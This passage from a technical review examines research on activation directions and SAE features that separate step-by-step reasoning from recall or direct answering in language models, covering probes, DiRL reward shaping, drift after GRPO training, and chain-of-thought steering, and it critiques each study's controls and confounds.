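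| Difference of means | 18 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Probe's weight vector, used as a direction | 12 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Full probe | 12 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Probe with random labels | – | 0.488 | 0.482 |

Overfitting is a risk with 400 examples in 1,024 dimensions, but the chance-level score with random labels confirms that it didn't produce the perfect scores on held-out questions. This check can't rule out an effect of wording, because shuffling the labels removes every real difference between the groups, including any difference in wording.

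### Wording

TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives each word in a text a number. This is how often the word occurs in the text, multiplied by a factor that grows with the word's rarity in the whole collection, so "remainder" counts for much more than "the". A classifier that uses these numbers has no information about word order or meaning, but it still reached an AUROC of 0.991. It misclassified 16 of 400 questions, while the difference of means misclassified one.

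Nabi infers from this gap that the activations contain more information for telling the two sets of questions apart than word statistics do, but accepts that wording could still explain the separation. The 15 extra questions are weak evidence of anything beyond wording, because the TF-IDF classifier had to learn which words matter from 320 training questions, while a language model has already learned that "dozen" and "twelve" are related. The separation is also present after the first of the 28 layers, where the difference of means had an AUROC of about 0.992, nearly the same as TF-IDF's.

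Matching on one surface property also leaves differences in the others. Sahoo and colleagues restricted their comparison of reasoning types to the two benchmarks with four answer options, but their probe remained almost perfect, since the two sources still differed in vocabulary and subject. Nabi suggests matching on the TF-IDF score, which would require still more data. The test would then need maths problems worded like trivia and trivia worded like maths problems. If the direction still ranked them correctly, word frequencies could not explain the ranking.

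### Topic

Ramdan controlled for topic by comparing recall and reasoning questions within single subjects, such as physics and geography. One direction separated the two types of question with AUROCs of 0.996 to 1.000. Ramdan tested twelve models from five families, with 70 million to 30 billion parameters, while Nabi tested a single small model.

This comparison rules out the simplest topic explanation, that the direction separates mathematics from general knowledge. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that the direction tracks calculation, because physics questions that take reasoning usually contain quantities, while questions that ask for a definition usually don't. A harder test would use questions that need inference but no numbers, such as in which of two cities the sun rises first.

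Ramdan also applied the direction to MMLU questions that models had answered wrongly, and it separated reasoning errors from factual errors with AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.951. Every answer in this test was wrong, so the direction could not have succeeded by detecting whether the model would get the question right.

According to Ramdan, the direction is also nearly perpendicular to correctness in all twelve models. This is limited evidence that the two are unrelated, because a model can have several correctness directions, and a reasoning direction can be perpendicular to one and overlap with another. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) computed one correctness direction each from general science questions, high-school biology questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Across five models, no two of these directions had a cosine above 0.31,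 and most cosines were within 0.17 of zero. Random directions are also nearly perpendicular to all of them, so being nearly perpendicular to correctness doesn't distinguish a reasoning direction from a random one.

### Whether one direction means one dimension

Nabi argues that the equal scores in the table are evidence against the model representing length, topic and format along different directions. If it did, a full probe could combine those directions and should beat any single one. The difference of means matched the full probe to four decimal places, so Nabi concludes that the distinction is effectively one-dimensional, at least for classifying these 400 questions.

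But a linear probe for two classes is a single direction, its normalised weight vector w. The table's rows for the full probe and for w therefore had to have the same AUROC. Only the difference of means could have had a different one.

That comparison doesn't measure how many dimensions separate the groups either, because a difference of means combines everything that differs between them. Suppose a model stores length, topic and format along three perpendicular directions. The group averages lie 3 standard deviations apart on each, and the spread is the same in every direction. If the values are normally distributed, a separation of D standard deviations gives an AUROC of Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each property alone then has an AUROC of 0.983. The difference of means, r, is (3, 3, 3), so the groups are √27 ≈ 5.2 standard deviations apart along it, which gives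 an AUROC of 0.9999. The best linear probe points along Σ⁻¹r. This is parallel to r when the spread is equal in all directions, so one direction matches the full probe exactly although the model stores three properties.

If the spread is unequal, the probe can do better than the difference of means, but this doesn't show when both score at the ceiling. Suppose the probe separated the groups by 8 standard deviations and the difference of means by only 6. Each test split contains 40 reasoning and 40 recall questions, which form 1,600 pairs. Even at 6 standard deviations, the chance that at least one pair is in the wrong order is below 2%, so both methods would almost always score 1.0000. A difference is easier to see on harder distinctions. *The Confidence Manifold* studied whether activations reveal that a model's statement is correct. The AUROC was about 0.90, and the useful signal occupied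 3 to 8 dimensions in nine models.

A more informative test for Nabi's data would vary the properties separately, for example by comparing long and short questions that need the same inference. Ablating the difference of means and training a new probe would be less informative, because ablation makes the group averages equal, which is usually enough to make a linear probe fail. In the three-property example, it leaves the two groups with identical distributions. If a new probe succeeded after ablation, that would be evidence of further directions, but failure would be only weak evidence that there are none.

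### Two directions that both work

The difference of means and the probe's weight vector point in different directions. The cosine between them averaged 0.85 across layers, falling from about 0.99 at the first layer to about 0.73 (an angle of 43 degrees) near layer 15, where both directions had AUROCs at or near 1. Nabi acknowledges that perfect classification does not determine a unique direction, but treats the high average cosine as strong evidence for a low-dimensional structure because the two procedures are so different.

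Logistic regression and the difference of means are more alike than they look. If logistic regression starts with all its weights at zero and the groups are equally large, the first step of gradient descent points exactly along the difference of means. Later steps change the direction to correct individual mistakes, but there are few to correct on data this easy to separate. Both estimators also use the same questions, so a difference in wording would bias them in the same way.

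The disagreement matters for anyone who wants to intervene on the model. If two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.73, projecting out one removes only about 53% of the other's squared length. If the model used the probe's direction, ablating the difference of means could leave much of it in place. Nabi did no steering or ablation and does not claim that the model uses either direction.

### The direction after reinforcement learning

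Nabi then ran the same 400 questions through a public checkpoint, Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think. Its developer had trained it with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that favours answers that score above the average for the same problem. Nabi computed a new direction at each layer from the checkpoint's activations and measured its cosine similarity with the old one.

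The cosine averaged 0.453 for the difference of means and 0.445 for the probe's direction. It was high in the first layers, fell to 0.17 around layer 15, and partly recovered later. Nabi also measured drift, which is one minus the average cosine between the two models' activations on the same question. Drift rose from 0.013 at the first layer to 0.511 at the last. The reasoning and recall questions were still about as easy to separate, with an AUROC of 1.000 at the best layer and an accuracy of 0.995, or two mistakes instead of one.

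Nabi concludes that training preserved the distinction but moved the direction that carries it. The new direction still overlaps with the old one, however. In 1,024 dimensions, a cosine of 0.453 is more than 14 standard deviations above chance, and even the minimum cosine is more than 5 above. It is also unclear whether the change is related to reasoning, because a shift in the whole activation space would have moved the direction between any two groups of questions. As Nabi notes, testing this would require measuring the same cosines for directions unrelated to the task.

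Nabi gave each model its own direction, so the results don't show whether the old direction still sorts the questions in the new model. At a cosine of 0.45, the two groups' averages would lie 45% as far apart along the old direction as along the new one. That could still separate the groups almost perfectly if the activations vary little enough along the old direction.

### Where the checkpoint came from

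The comparison isolates reinforcement learning only if both models started from the same weights. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, released two versions of this model. Qwen says that Qwen3-0.6B-Base has had only pretraining. Qwen3-0.6B has also had post-training, according to ModuleLLM's *Qwen3-0.6B*, a guide for running the model on small devices. The checkpoint descends from Qwen3-0.6B, according to yuanmodel's *Model Card for Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think-Liger*. Nabi describes the starting model only as a "custom Qwen3-0.6B base implementation", which could mean either version.

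If Nabi used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the measured changes include all of Qwen's post-training, and GRPO may have caused only a small part of them. The size of the changes makes this plausible, since the GRPO run raised GSM8K accuracy only from 56.3% to 60.7% in the developer's own tests. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used one shared sparse autoencoder to compare 13 checkpoints from the GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They also found that change grew with depth, but it was small and gradual, with most of it in roughly ten features. Many of the features that grew stronger concerned formatting, such as breaks between steps.

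*RL's Razor* (2025) compared how similarly models arrange the same inputs before and after fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The measure depends on which inputs lie close together, and rotating the whole space would not change it, so the 0.94 doesn't directly contradict Nabi's cosines. The two studies make it more likely that something besides a short GRPO run contributed to a drift of 0.51, but they can't establish which weights Nabi used. Repeating the comparison with Qwen3-0.6B would answer that question.

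The checkpoint's training used GSM8K, which also supplies some of Nabi's reasoning questions but none of the recall questions. So even if the weights match, training may have changed the model's representations of one group more than those of the other.

### How DiRL uses a fixed direction

Reinforcement learning for reasoning works better if the model tries varied solutions, so several methods reward answers that differ from one another. But an answer can differ because it contains a new line of reasoning or because it varies a memorized pattern. Xia and colleagues' method, DiRL, uses a direction to decide which kind of difference to reward.

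DiRL computes its difference-of-means direction, k, from activations at the last token of each prompt. Xia and colleagues, unlike Nabi, included mathematics in both groups. GPT-4o rated problems from MATH by how many non-routine steps they take, and was told not to raise a score because a problem contains numbers. Problems that need one standard formula went into the memory group. This should make k less sensitive to whether a prompt is mathematical, although the reasoning group also contains GSM8K and the memory group contains trivia.

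Xia and colleagues compute k once. In each round of training, the model writes 16 answers to a problem. A correct answer gets a reward of r = +1 and an incorrect one gets r = −1. DiRL then adjusts these rewards as follows.

1. For each token of an answer, it computes φₜ = W(e(yₜ) − pₜ). Here pₜ is the list of probabilities that the model gave to every possible next token, e(yₜ) has a 1 for the token it wrote and 0 elsewhere, and W is the output matrix. The vector φₜ is the change in the final activation that would most increase the probability of that token.
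2. It adds these vectors up, giving each one the weight σ(hₜᵀk), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Tokens further towards the reasoning side count more. The sum Φ approximates how training on the answer would change the model.
3. It sorts the answers into a reasoning group and a memorization group by the sign of their average projection onto k.
4. It scores novelty as ν = √(1 − Σ wⱼSⱼ²), or 0 if the expression under the root is negative. Sⱼ is the cosine between this answer's Φ and that of another answer j in the reasoning group, and correct answers get larger weights wⱼ. Answers in both groups are thus compared only with reasoning answers.
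5. It rescales ν to run from 0 to 1 within each group. The reward becomes r + λν for reasoning answers and r − λν for memorization answers.

GRPO then subtracts the average reward of the 16 answers from each reward and divides by the standard deviation.

The adjustment can outweigh correctness. Xia and colleagues list λ = 1.0 among their training settings but also call 1.5 the default. At 1.5, the most novel answer in the memorization group receives −0.5 if it is correct, and the most novel answer in the reasoning group receives +0.5 if it is wrong, so training would favour the wrong answer. Whether the adjustment helps depends on how well the sign of a projection onto k identifies memorized answers. Xia and colleagues derived k from prompts but applied it to answer text, where zero may not separate reasoning from memory.

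The fairest comparison is with G²RL, an earlier method that also rewards novelty in gradient space but uses no reasoning direction. The table shows the percentage of problems that each of the two models solved on a single attempt. AMC and AIME are mathematics competitions.

| Benchmark | 1.7B: GRPO | 1.7B: G²RL | 1.7B: DiRL | 4B: GRPO | 4B: G²RL | 4B: DiRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 37.6 | 40.5 | 43.6 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 61.0 |
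| AIME 2024 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 17.0 | 19.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 18.3 |
| GPQA | 22.7 | 23.2 | 25.8 | 32.3 | 35.9 | 39.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 34.6 | 40.2 | 41.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 | 58.3 |

DiRL was best in every row, with an average lead over G²RL of 1.9 points in the smaller model and 4.1 in the larger. Some individual leads mean little. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so the leads there amount to less than one problem, and the smaller model's 25.8% on GPQA is about what guessing among four options gives. Xia and colleagues also compared values of λ by their accuracy on AIME 2025, which favours DiRL in that row.

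GSM-Symbolic is a more direct test of what DiRL is supposed to improve. The smaller model solved 77% of the problems with DiRL and 67% with G²RL, and the larger model solved 93% with DiRL and 80% with G²RL. These results are good evidence that DiRL's gains carry over to altered problems, but weaker evidence that k measures reasoning, because there was no comparison with a random direction.

### What the drift result means for DiRL

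Xia and colleagues tested whether the direction stays stable during training, although Nabi says DiRL's design assumes this without testing it directly. They recomputed the direction at successive checkpoints and found that by the end of training it had turned by only 5.75 degrees in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 4.86 degrees in the 4-billion-parameter one. These angles correspond to cosines of about 0.995, compared with Nabi's average of 0.453, or 63 degrees.

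They also tried the original direction on activations from the trained models, a test missing from Nabi's comparison. Its accuracy at telling reasoning prompts from memory prompts went from 0.926 to 0.924 in the smaller model and stayed above 0.84 in the larger one. These scores are well below the maximum, so a serious loss of alignment would probably have lowered them noticeably.

The two studies differ in model size and training data, and Xia and colleagues measured only the final layer, while Nabi averaged over all 28. Xia and colleagues' result is the better guide to what happens during DiRL training because they followed their own models from known starting weights. Nabi does not claim that DiRL fails, and points out that a fixed direction could help early in training even if the model later moved away from it.

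Nabi's result is more relevant to someone who takes a direction from one released model and uses it to monitor another. The two models share an architecture and a name, but their directions were 63 degrees apart on average. Even if Qwen's post-training caused most of that change, a monitor built on the old direction would need testing on the new model before use.

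## The same question with and without an instruction to reason

Maths problems and trivia questions differ in so many ways that matching can't remove every difference. An instruction contrast avoids this by using each question twice, once with a request to reason step by step and once with a request to answer immediately. Suppose the activation for question q under instruction i is the sum of a part that depends on the question, a part that depends on the instruction, and a part that depends on the combination:

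h(q, i) = t(q) + s(i) + u(q, i)

Subtracting the two activations for the same question removes t(q), and with it the question's topic, length and vocabulary. The average over all questions is then

r = s(steps) − s(direct) + average of [u(q, steps) − u(q, direct)]

The two s terms contain everything the instructions do to the model, including the effect of their wording and the model's preparation for its answer, since an answer with steps is longer and opens with different words. The last term depends on which questions the researcher used, so topic can still influence the direction indirectly.

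Comparing the same question with and without an instruction to reason makes it hard to tell whether a direction starts a computation or only a style of answering. Writing out steps is itself a way for a language model to compute, because each new token gets its own pass through the layers and becomes input for later tokens. A direction that only made the model open with "Let's" could therefore raise its accuracy a lot by leading it to write out steps. Higher accuracy without longer output would be better evidence that the direction affects computation, as would a change in how the model uses the same written steps.

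### Triggering chain of thought through SAE features

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, looked for SAE features that make a model reason step by step even when the prompt asks for a direct answer. They ran each model on 1,000 GSM8K training problems under both instructions and recorded the SAE features just before the model produced the first token of its answer. For each feature, they subtracted its average activation under the direct prompt from its average under the step-by-step prompt, and shortlisted the features with the largest absolute differences. They then steered the shortlisted features one at a time on training problems and selected those with a consistently positive effect.

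To steer feature k, they increase the value the SAE computes for it by α times that value's average size. They decode the SAE's output with and without this change and add the difference to the model's activation. Everything that the change leaves alone cancels, so the result is

h′ = h + (z′ₖ − zₖ)dₖ

where zₖ and z′ₖ are the feature's activations before and after the change and dₖ is its dictionary direction. This is ordinary steering along one direction. (In the Qwen models, whose SAEs keep only the 192 most active features, raising one feature can also push out another.) He and colleagues steer only at the first generation step and then let the model continue normally.

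They used one feature in each Llama model, five in each Qwen model and ten in each Gemma model. The test tasks were GSM8K, GPQA and one task from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In the BBH task, the model uses a few clues to work out how three objects are arranged. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. CoT means ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

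| Model | GSM8K: direct | GSM8K: steered | GSM8K: CoT | BBH: direct | BBH: steered | BBH: CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 24.5 (17) | 73.3 (83) | 79.3 (234) | 50.8 (3) | 61.6 (53) | 77.2 (146) |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 46.7 (12) | 88.8 (53) | 96.1 (268) | 94.0 (7) | 93.6 (40) | 100.0 (226) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9 (14) | 60.6 (357) | 59.7 (400) | 39.6 (13) | 66.4 (301) | 82.8 (537) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 (32) | 60.0 (141) | 61.1 (421) | 83.2 (13) | 88.4 (74) | 98.8 (458) |
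| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4 (6) | 74.0 (243) | 78.1 (193) | 59.6 (5) | 65.6 (191) | 50.0 (161) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2 (5) | 70.9 (101) | 92.7 (181) | 86.4 (4) | 95.6 (36) | 95.2 (136) |

Steering raised average GSM8K accuracy across the six models from 23% to 71%, compared with 78% for CoT prompting. Steering random features did not have this effect. When He and colleagues tried it in LLaMA-3.1-8B, accuracy averaged 26.1% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points.

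Steered answers averaged 163 tokens on GSM8K, compared with 283 under CoT prompting and 14 for direct answers. In every model, steered answers were at least four times as long as direct ones, so the gains could come entirely from the written steps.

The CoT scores may also be too low for some models. On GPQA, Qwen3-4B's step-by-step answers averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of 12, which suggests that a limit of about 512 tokens cut off nearly all of them. Accuracy was 18.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. He and colleagues attribute the weak GPQA results to the task's limited reliance on multi-step reasoning, but unfinished answers are a likelier explanation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained to reason at length, gave step-by-step answers on GPQA that averaged over 3,500 tokens. Its accuracy rose from 34.3% to 41.4% with steering and to 42.9% with CoT prompting.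 If the shorter limit also applied to GSM8K, steering may have matched CoT prompting in the Qwen models partly because more of the steered answers were complete.

In one case, steering raised accuracy without lengthening the answers. When He and colleagues steered LLaMA-3.1-8B under the CoT prompt, its GSM8K accuracy rose from 79.3% to 84.1%, while its answers shortened from 234 to 227 tokens. The accuracy gain is about three standard errors, but four of the other five models changed by at most 1.4 points, and there was no random-feature control under this prompt. The feature may have improved the reasoning or only made the model state its final answer more reliably.

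### How much the first word explains

He et al. also examined how steering changed LLaMA-3.1-8B's predictions for the first token on GSM8K. Without steering, the most likely tokens looked like the start of an answer, such as "$" or "16". With steering, the most likely token was "Let". Steering the single feature after the first step had much less effect, and soon had none.

Both findings are consistent with the feature selecting only the opening word, after which the model continues as it would after any answer that began that way. An experimenter could test this by starting the unsteered model's answer with "Let" and having it continue. If its accuracy rose as much as with steering, the feature would have contributed only the first word. If steering raised accuracy more, the difference would come from later tokens drawing on the altered activation through attention. He and colleagues do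 not report this control.

The feature also seems unnecessary for many step-by-step answers. He and colleagues measured its highest activation during the first 20 steps of answers to 200 GSM8K problems. It averaged 0.10 (standard deviation 0.41) under the CoT prompt and 0.01 under the direct prompt. Because these activations cannot be negative, the large spread suggests that the feature stayed near zero in most step-by-step answers. Its correlation with the type of prompt was 0.14, so the prompt accounted for about 2% of its variance. The feature also had almost no correlation with whether the answer was right, so He and colleagues call it an indicator of a reasoning mode rather than a predictor of correctness.

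### Wording, format and suppression

The two prompts differ in more than the request to reason. Unlike the direct prompt, the CoT prompt for the Llama models describes the model as a logical reasoning assistant, lists three stages of work, and requires a final sentence that begins "Therefore, the answer is". To check whether the feature depends on the wording, He and colleagues tried prompts that asked LLaMA-3.1-8B to think carefully, to explain its answer, or to solve the problem carefully. All three activated the feature, sometimes more strongly than the CoT prompt, so it isn't tied to the phrase "step by step". However, all three required the same final sentence as the CoT prompt.

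Another prompt asked the model to restate the problem using words such as "First" and "Next", without doing any calculations, then give the answer. It activated the feature even less than the direct prompt did. This is good evidence that a request for a step-by-step layout is not enough to activate the feature. But He and colleagues' wording of this prompt, like the direct prompt, does not include the required final sentence, so the feature may respond to that requirement. Adding the sentence to the direct prompt would be a simple way to test this.

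They also suppressed 25 features in Qwen3-4B at every token while it followed the CoT prompt. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1% on GSM8K and from 98.8% to 62.8% on BBH, although the answers still averaged over 400 tokens. He and colleagues correctly conclude that a long answer alone is not enough for reliable reasoning. But the suppressed model also did worse than the same model did when answering directly, which scored 34.5% on GSM8K and 83.2% on BBH. If suppression had only switched off reasoning, accuracy should have fallen to about those levels. The further loss suggests that suppression damaged the model more generally, or that the model wrote faulty steps and then relied on them. Suppressing 25 random features would help distinguish these explanations, but He and colleagues don't report doing so. The features are therefore still candidates by the definition used here, even though steering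 them has a strong effect.

The features found also depend on the questions, even though every question appears under both instructions. He and colleagues repeated the search with questions from GPQA and BBH and compared the top 25 features from each dataset. Their overlap scores correspond to 5 shared features for GSM8K and GPQA, 4 for GSM8K and BBH, and 11 for GPQA and BBH. A feature found with GPQA questions still improved accuracy on GSM8K and BBH. Different features can apparently trigger similar behaviour, so a feature that works isn't necessarily the only one the model depends on.

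### The dense baseline

For comparison, He and colleagues computed an ordinary difference of means at the last prompt token on GSM8K training problems. They call it a dense direction because it is not limited to a few SAE features. They added α times this vector at the first generation step under the direct prompt, and tuned α on validation problems. They used the same vector on GSM8K test problems and on BBH.

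| Model | GSM8K: dense | GSM8K: SAE | BBH: dense | BBH: SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 68.4 (88) | 73.3 (83) | 56.0 (3) | 61.6 (53) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.6 (32) | 60.0 (141) | 83.6 (13) | 88.4 (74) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16.2 (46) | 74.0 (243) | 59.6 (5) | 65.6 (191) |

The dense vector came close to the SAE feature only for LLaMA-3.1-8B on GSM8K, and it had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B. He and colleagues suggest that it mixes reasoning with formatting, verbosity and other effects of the prompt. That is plausible, but the comparison favours the SAE features because He and colleagues had already selected them for their effect when steered. A fairer baseline would also select from several dense vectors, for instance from different layers or token positions. The dense steering was also extreme, since all three models used α = 10, which, if the formula is taken literally, moves the activation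 by ten times the distance between the two averages.

With the dense vector, LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy on BBH rose from 50.8% to 56.0%. Written steps could not have caused the gain, because the average answer stayed at three tokens. But the gain is 13 of 250 questions, and each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could explain it.

Zhang and Viteri (2024) had more success with dense vectors in an earlier study, *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*. They gave the model about 300 questions, with instructions either to think step by step or to answer immediately without elaboration, and averaged activations over token positions, including the generated text. Adding the resulting vector gave Llama3 8B an average accuracy of 71.5% on four benchmarks, compared with 69.8% for CoT prompting. Mistral 7B averaged 51.2% to 51.4%, depending on how they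 added the vector, compared with 50.1% for CoT prompting.

These results are hard to interpret because Zhang and Viteri don't report output lengths or the unsteered models' accuracy without CoT prompting. In one of their examples, unsteered Mistral works through a basketball problem in numbered steps but doesn't account for each school sending two teams. The steered model does, and gets the right answer. If the models usually wrote out steps without steering, we could infer little from the comparable accuracy about what the vector added.

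### Vectors from successful and failed reasoning

Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, compared activations on examples the model had solved with activations on either examples it had failed or strings of 75 random characters. The prompts therefore didn't differ in whether they asked for reasoning. When the negative examples are random strings, the vector may mostly separate ordinary text from gibberish.

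They tested Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B on indirect object identification, in which the model completes sentences like "John gave the groceries to" with the name of the other person in the story. They tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on bAbI, a set of short deduction problems, and on GSM8K. They added the vector at the middle layer and varied α from −1 to 1 for the Pythia models and from −3 to 3 for Mistral.

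Accuracy improved somewhat in all three models, but Højer and colleagues plot the gains as curves without giving numbers. They describe the Pythia gains as slight, and the average change in the probability of the right name in Pythia-2.8B as minute. Mistral's accuracy improved on both bAbI and GSM8K. The bAbI vector raised GSM8K accuracy almost as much as GSM8K's own vector did, and the GSM8K vector also helped on bAbI. They take this transfer as a sign that the vector captures something about how the model processes reasoning tasks in general.

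Output length isn't a problem in the name and bAbI tasks, because Højer and colleagues scored the model's next-token predictions among the possible answers. Any gain came without written steps, but it may still reflect a preference for certain answers. The Pythia-2.8B vector worked mainly when the names appeared in one particular order, so Højer and colleagues suspect it encodes the position of the right name. They report no random-vector control.

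The GSM8K gain appeared at negative α, which should have pushed the model away from successful reasoning. This may be because Højer and colleagues often computed the vector as the first principal component of the differences between positive and negative examples. A principal component has no natural sign, so its negative is equally valid. PCA also normally subtracts the average first. If their software did this, it removed the average difference between success and failure, and the vector was instead the direction in which the individual differences varied most.

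### Learning to Ponder

In *Learning to Ponder*, He and Tang (2025) put "Let's think step by step about this problem" before each maths question in one set of prompts and "The answer is" in the other. Their vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two sets, scaled to unit length. "The answer is" isn't really an instruction to answer directly, and it reads oddly before a question, so the vector may partly reflect how natural the prompt is.

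The FR-Ponder system also trains a small network, the controller, to decide how many times to add this vector, up to eight times with decreasing strength. The controller learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on accuracy, the amount of computation and several features of the text. These features include phrases such as "Given that" and "Let me check" that mark stages of a solution, so training directly rewards a style of reasoning as well as correct answers.

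The results look like what better computation would produce. On GSM8K, compared with a plain request to solve the problem, FR-Ponder raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 75% to 82% and cut its average output from 436 to 296 tokens. For Llama-3-8B, accuracy rose from 59% to 72% and average output fell from 195 to 105 tokens. The baseline answers were already long, so these models were probably writing out steps even without the vector.

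He and Tang limited every answer to 500 tokens. The Qwen baselines averaged exactly 500 tokens on MATH-500, so the limit apparently cut off every answer, and many GSM8K answers probably reached it too. Some of FR-Ponder's gains may therefore come from finishing answers within the limit. This is less likely for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, because its baseline answers averaged well below the limit. Even there, the trained controller may produce the gain regardless of which vector it adds. Training another controller with a random vector would show how much the contrast contributed, but He and Tang don't report doing this.

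### Thinking and non-thinking answers

In *The Tell-Tale Norm* (ICML 2026), Zhang, Ding and colleagues compared two complete answers to the same problem, one with an explicit chain of thought and one that tried to answer directly. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each layer on activations from MMLU-Pro. For every feature, they averaged the activation over all tokens in each answer, then subtracted the direct answer's average from the chain-of-thought answer's. They took the five features with the largest differences as the layer's reasoning features.

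In Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, these features stayed fairly weak through the early and middle layers, then rose sharply in roughly the last quarter. An automatic search for the point of greatest change put the transition in about the same place. Zhang and colleagues found a more gradual increase in LLaMA3. They interpret the late rise as a distinct thinking state that begins before the model writes the next token.

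However, the averages come from answers with different words, and the model selects its next word in the last layers. In Qwen3-8B, the top features at layer 20 were most active on words such as "polynomial" and "vector", and those at layer 30 on words such as "but", "so" and "thus". Zhang and colleagues regard these layer 30 words as signs that the model is controlling its reasoning, and note that non-thinking answers usually contain fewer of them. Features that only helped to produce such words would give the same result. Whether SAE features of this kind respond to reasoning or to particular words is a separate dispute.

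The length (ℓ₂ norm) of the activation vector rose over the same layers. Its rank correlation with the reasoning features across layers was 0.84 to 0.88 in four models. But any two quantities that grow with depth will correlate like this, so the comparison needs five features chosen without regard to reasoning as a control. To test for a causal role, Zhang and colleagues shrank unusually long activations in the last quarter of the layers to a tenth of their length. In Qwen3-14B, this lowered accuracy much more than shrinking the same number of randomly chosen activations. However, shrinking a longer vector to a tenth removes more from it, including any information unrelated to reasoning.

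In their data from the last quarter of the layers of Qwen3-4B and Llama3-8B, a weighted sum of only five SAE features had an average cosine of 0.87 with the dense direction, the difference between the thinking and non-thinking averages. About three quarters of the dense direction's squared length therefore lay along this sum. Sparse and dense directions can be very similar, so using an SAE is probably not enough to separate reasoning from the style of the answer.

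An experiment in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) avoids differences in style by comparing a model's answers with and without steering on the same text. Any difference between the answers must therefore come from a change in how the model processes that text. The experiment first alters one step in a written chain of thought and checks whether the final answer changes. It then adds a "TrueThinking" vector to the activations at every token of that step, or subtracts it. If the model had answered correctly despite the altered step, adding the vector could make the step affect the answer. If the altered step had led to a wrong answer, subtracting the vector could remove the step's effect and restore the right answer. A random vector of the same length serves as a control.

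## Contrasts drawn inside a model's own output

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long chain of thought between opening and closing tags, then a separate answer for the user. A researcher can take both sides of a contrast from a single response, with the same question, instructions and model weights. But the model generates the words on each side, so the two sides can still differ in vocabulary, position and anything else that separates a rough draft from a finished answer.

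The two main searches described here used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training Llama-3.1-8B to imitate R1's responses. One search compared the model's thinking with its answers, and the other examined the moments in its thinking just before it changes its approach.

### Thinking tokens against answer tokens

For a case study of the distilled model, researchers drew 100 prompts from GSM8K and 100 from each of several MMLU subjects. The model responded once to each prompt, in at most 500 tokens for GSM8K and 1,025 for MMLU. The researchers labelled every token as thinking or answering, recorded its activation after each of the 32 layers, and subtracted the thinking average from the answering average, so higher values along the resulting direction indicate answering.

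From about layer 5, thinking and answer tokens separate clearly, and the gap grows with depth. The researchers then aligned the responses at the closing tag and averaged their projections onto the direction. The average jumped from negative to positive at the tag. The zero point is arbitrary, but the abruptness of the jump means position in the text can't explain it, because a direction that tracked how far the model had got through its response would change gradually. The tag itself could explain it, because every thinking token comes before the tag and every answer token after it. A direction that only encoded whether the tag had appeared would produce the same plot.

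The limits on response length may also have affected the contrast. A response that reached the limit while the model was still thinking contributed no answer tokens, so the answers come disproportionately from questions that needed little thinking. A second version of the contrast partly addresses this by using answers with no reasoning before them. The distilled model sometimes leaves the thinking region empty and answers immediately, and the researchers collected such answers to 100 GSM8K questions. The direction from these answers had an average cosine of 0.86 with the original, so the direction doesn't depend much on whether the model has already written out a solution.

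### Words, subjects and predictability

Thinking contains more words like "wait" and "maybe" than an answer does, and this difference in vocabulary could produce a direction without any change of mode. The researchers controlled for it by comparing each token only with itself. Let pₐ(w) and pₜ(w) be the shares of token w in the answers and in the thinking. Let d(w) be its average activation in answers minus its average in thinking, and m(w) the midpoint of those two averages. If we count only tokens that occur in both regions, the difference of means splits exactly into two sums:

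r = Σ ½[pₐ(w) + pₜ(w)] d(w) + Σ [pₐ(w) − pₜ(w)] m(w)

The second sum comes from differences in word frequency. Subtracting m(w) from every activation of w removes this sum and leaves the first, which contains only differences between activations of the same token. On 100 GSM8K prompts, the corrected direction had a cosine of 0.88 ± 0.02 with the raw one. This is good evidence that word frequencies alone don't explain the direction. However, the correction doesn't control for the surrounding words. The token "the" follows different text in a hesitant draft than in a polished summary, and attention carries information about that text into the token's activation.

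The direction also depends on the subject. Directions from GSM8K, college mathematics and abstract algebra were similar to one another, as were those from philosophy and US history, but the two groups were not well aligned. The directions still have something in common, since all the cosines between subjects were above 0.32, and a single direction computed from all the MMLU subjects still showed a jump at the tag in each subject tested. The researchers do not know why the subjects differ. One possibility is that each subject's direction includes the format of its answers, and that maths answers have their own format, with equations and a marked final result. The researchers used only mathematics in their remaining experiments.

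Thinking and answering also differ in how predictable their tokens are. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that answer tokens score 3 to 20% higher than thinking tokens on a measure based on log-probability. The same-token control doesn't remove this difference, because the same token can be easier to predict in one region than the other.

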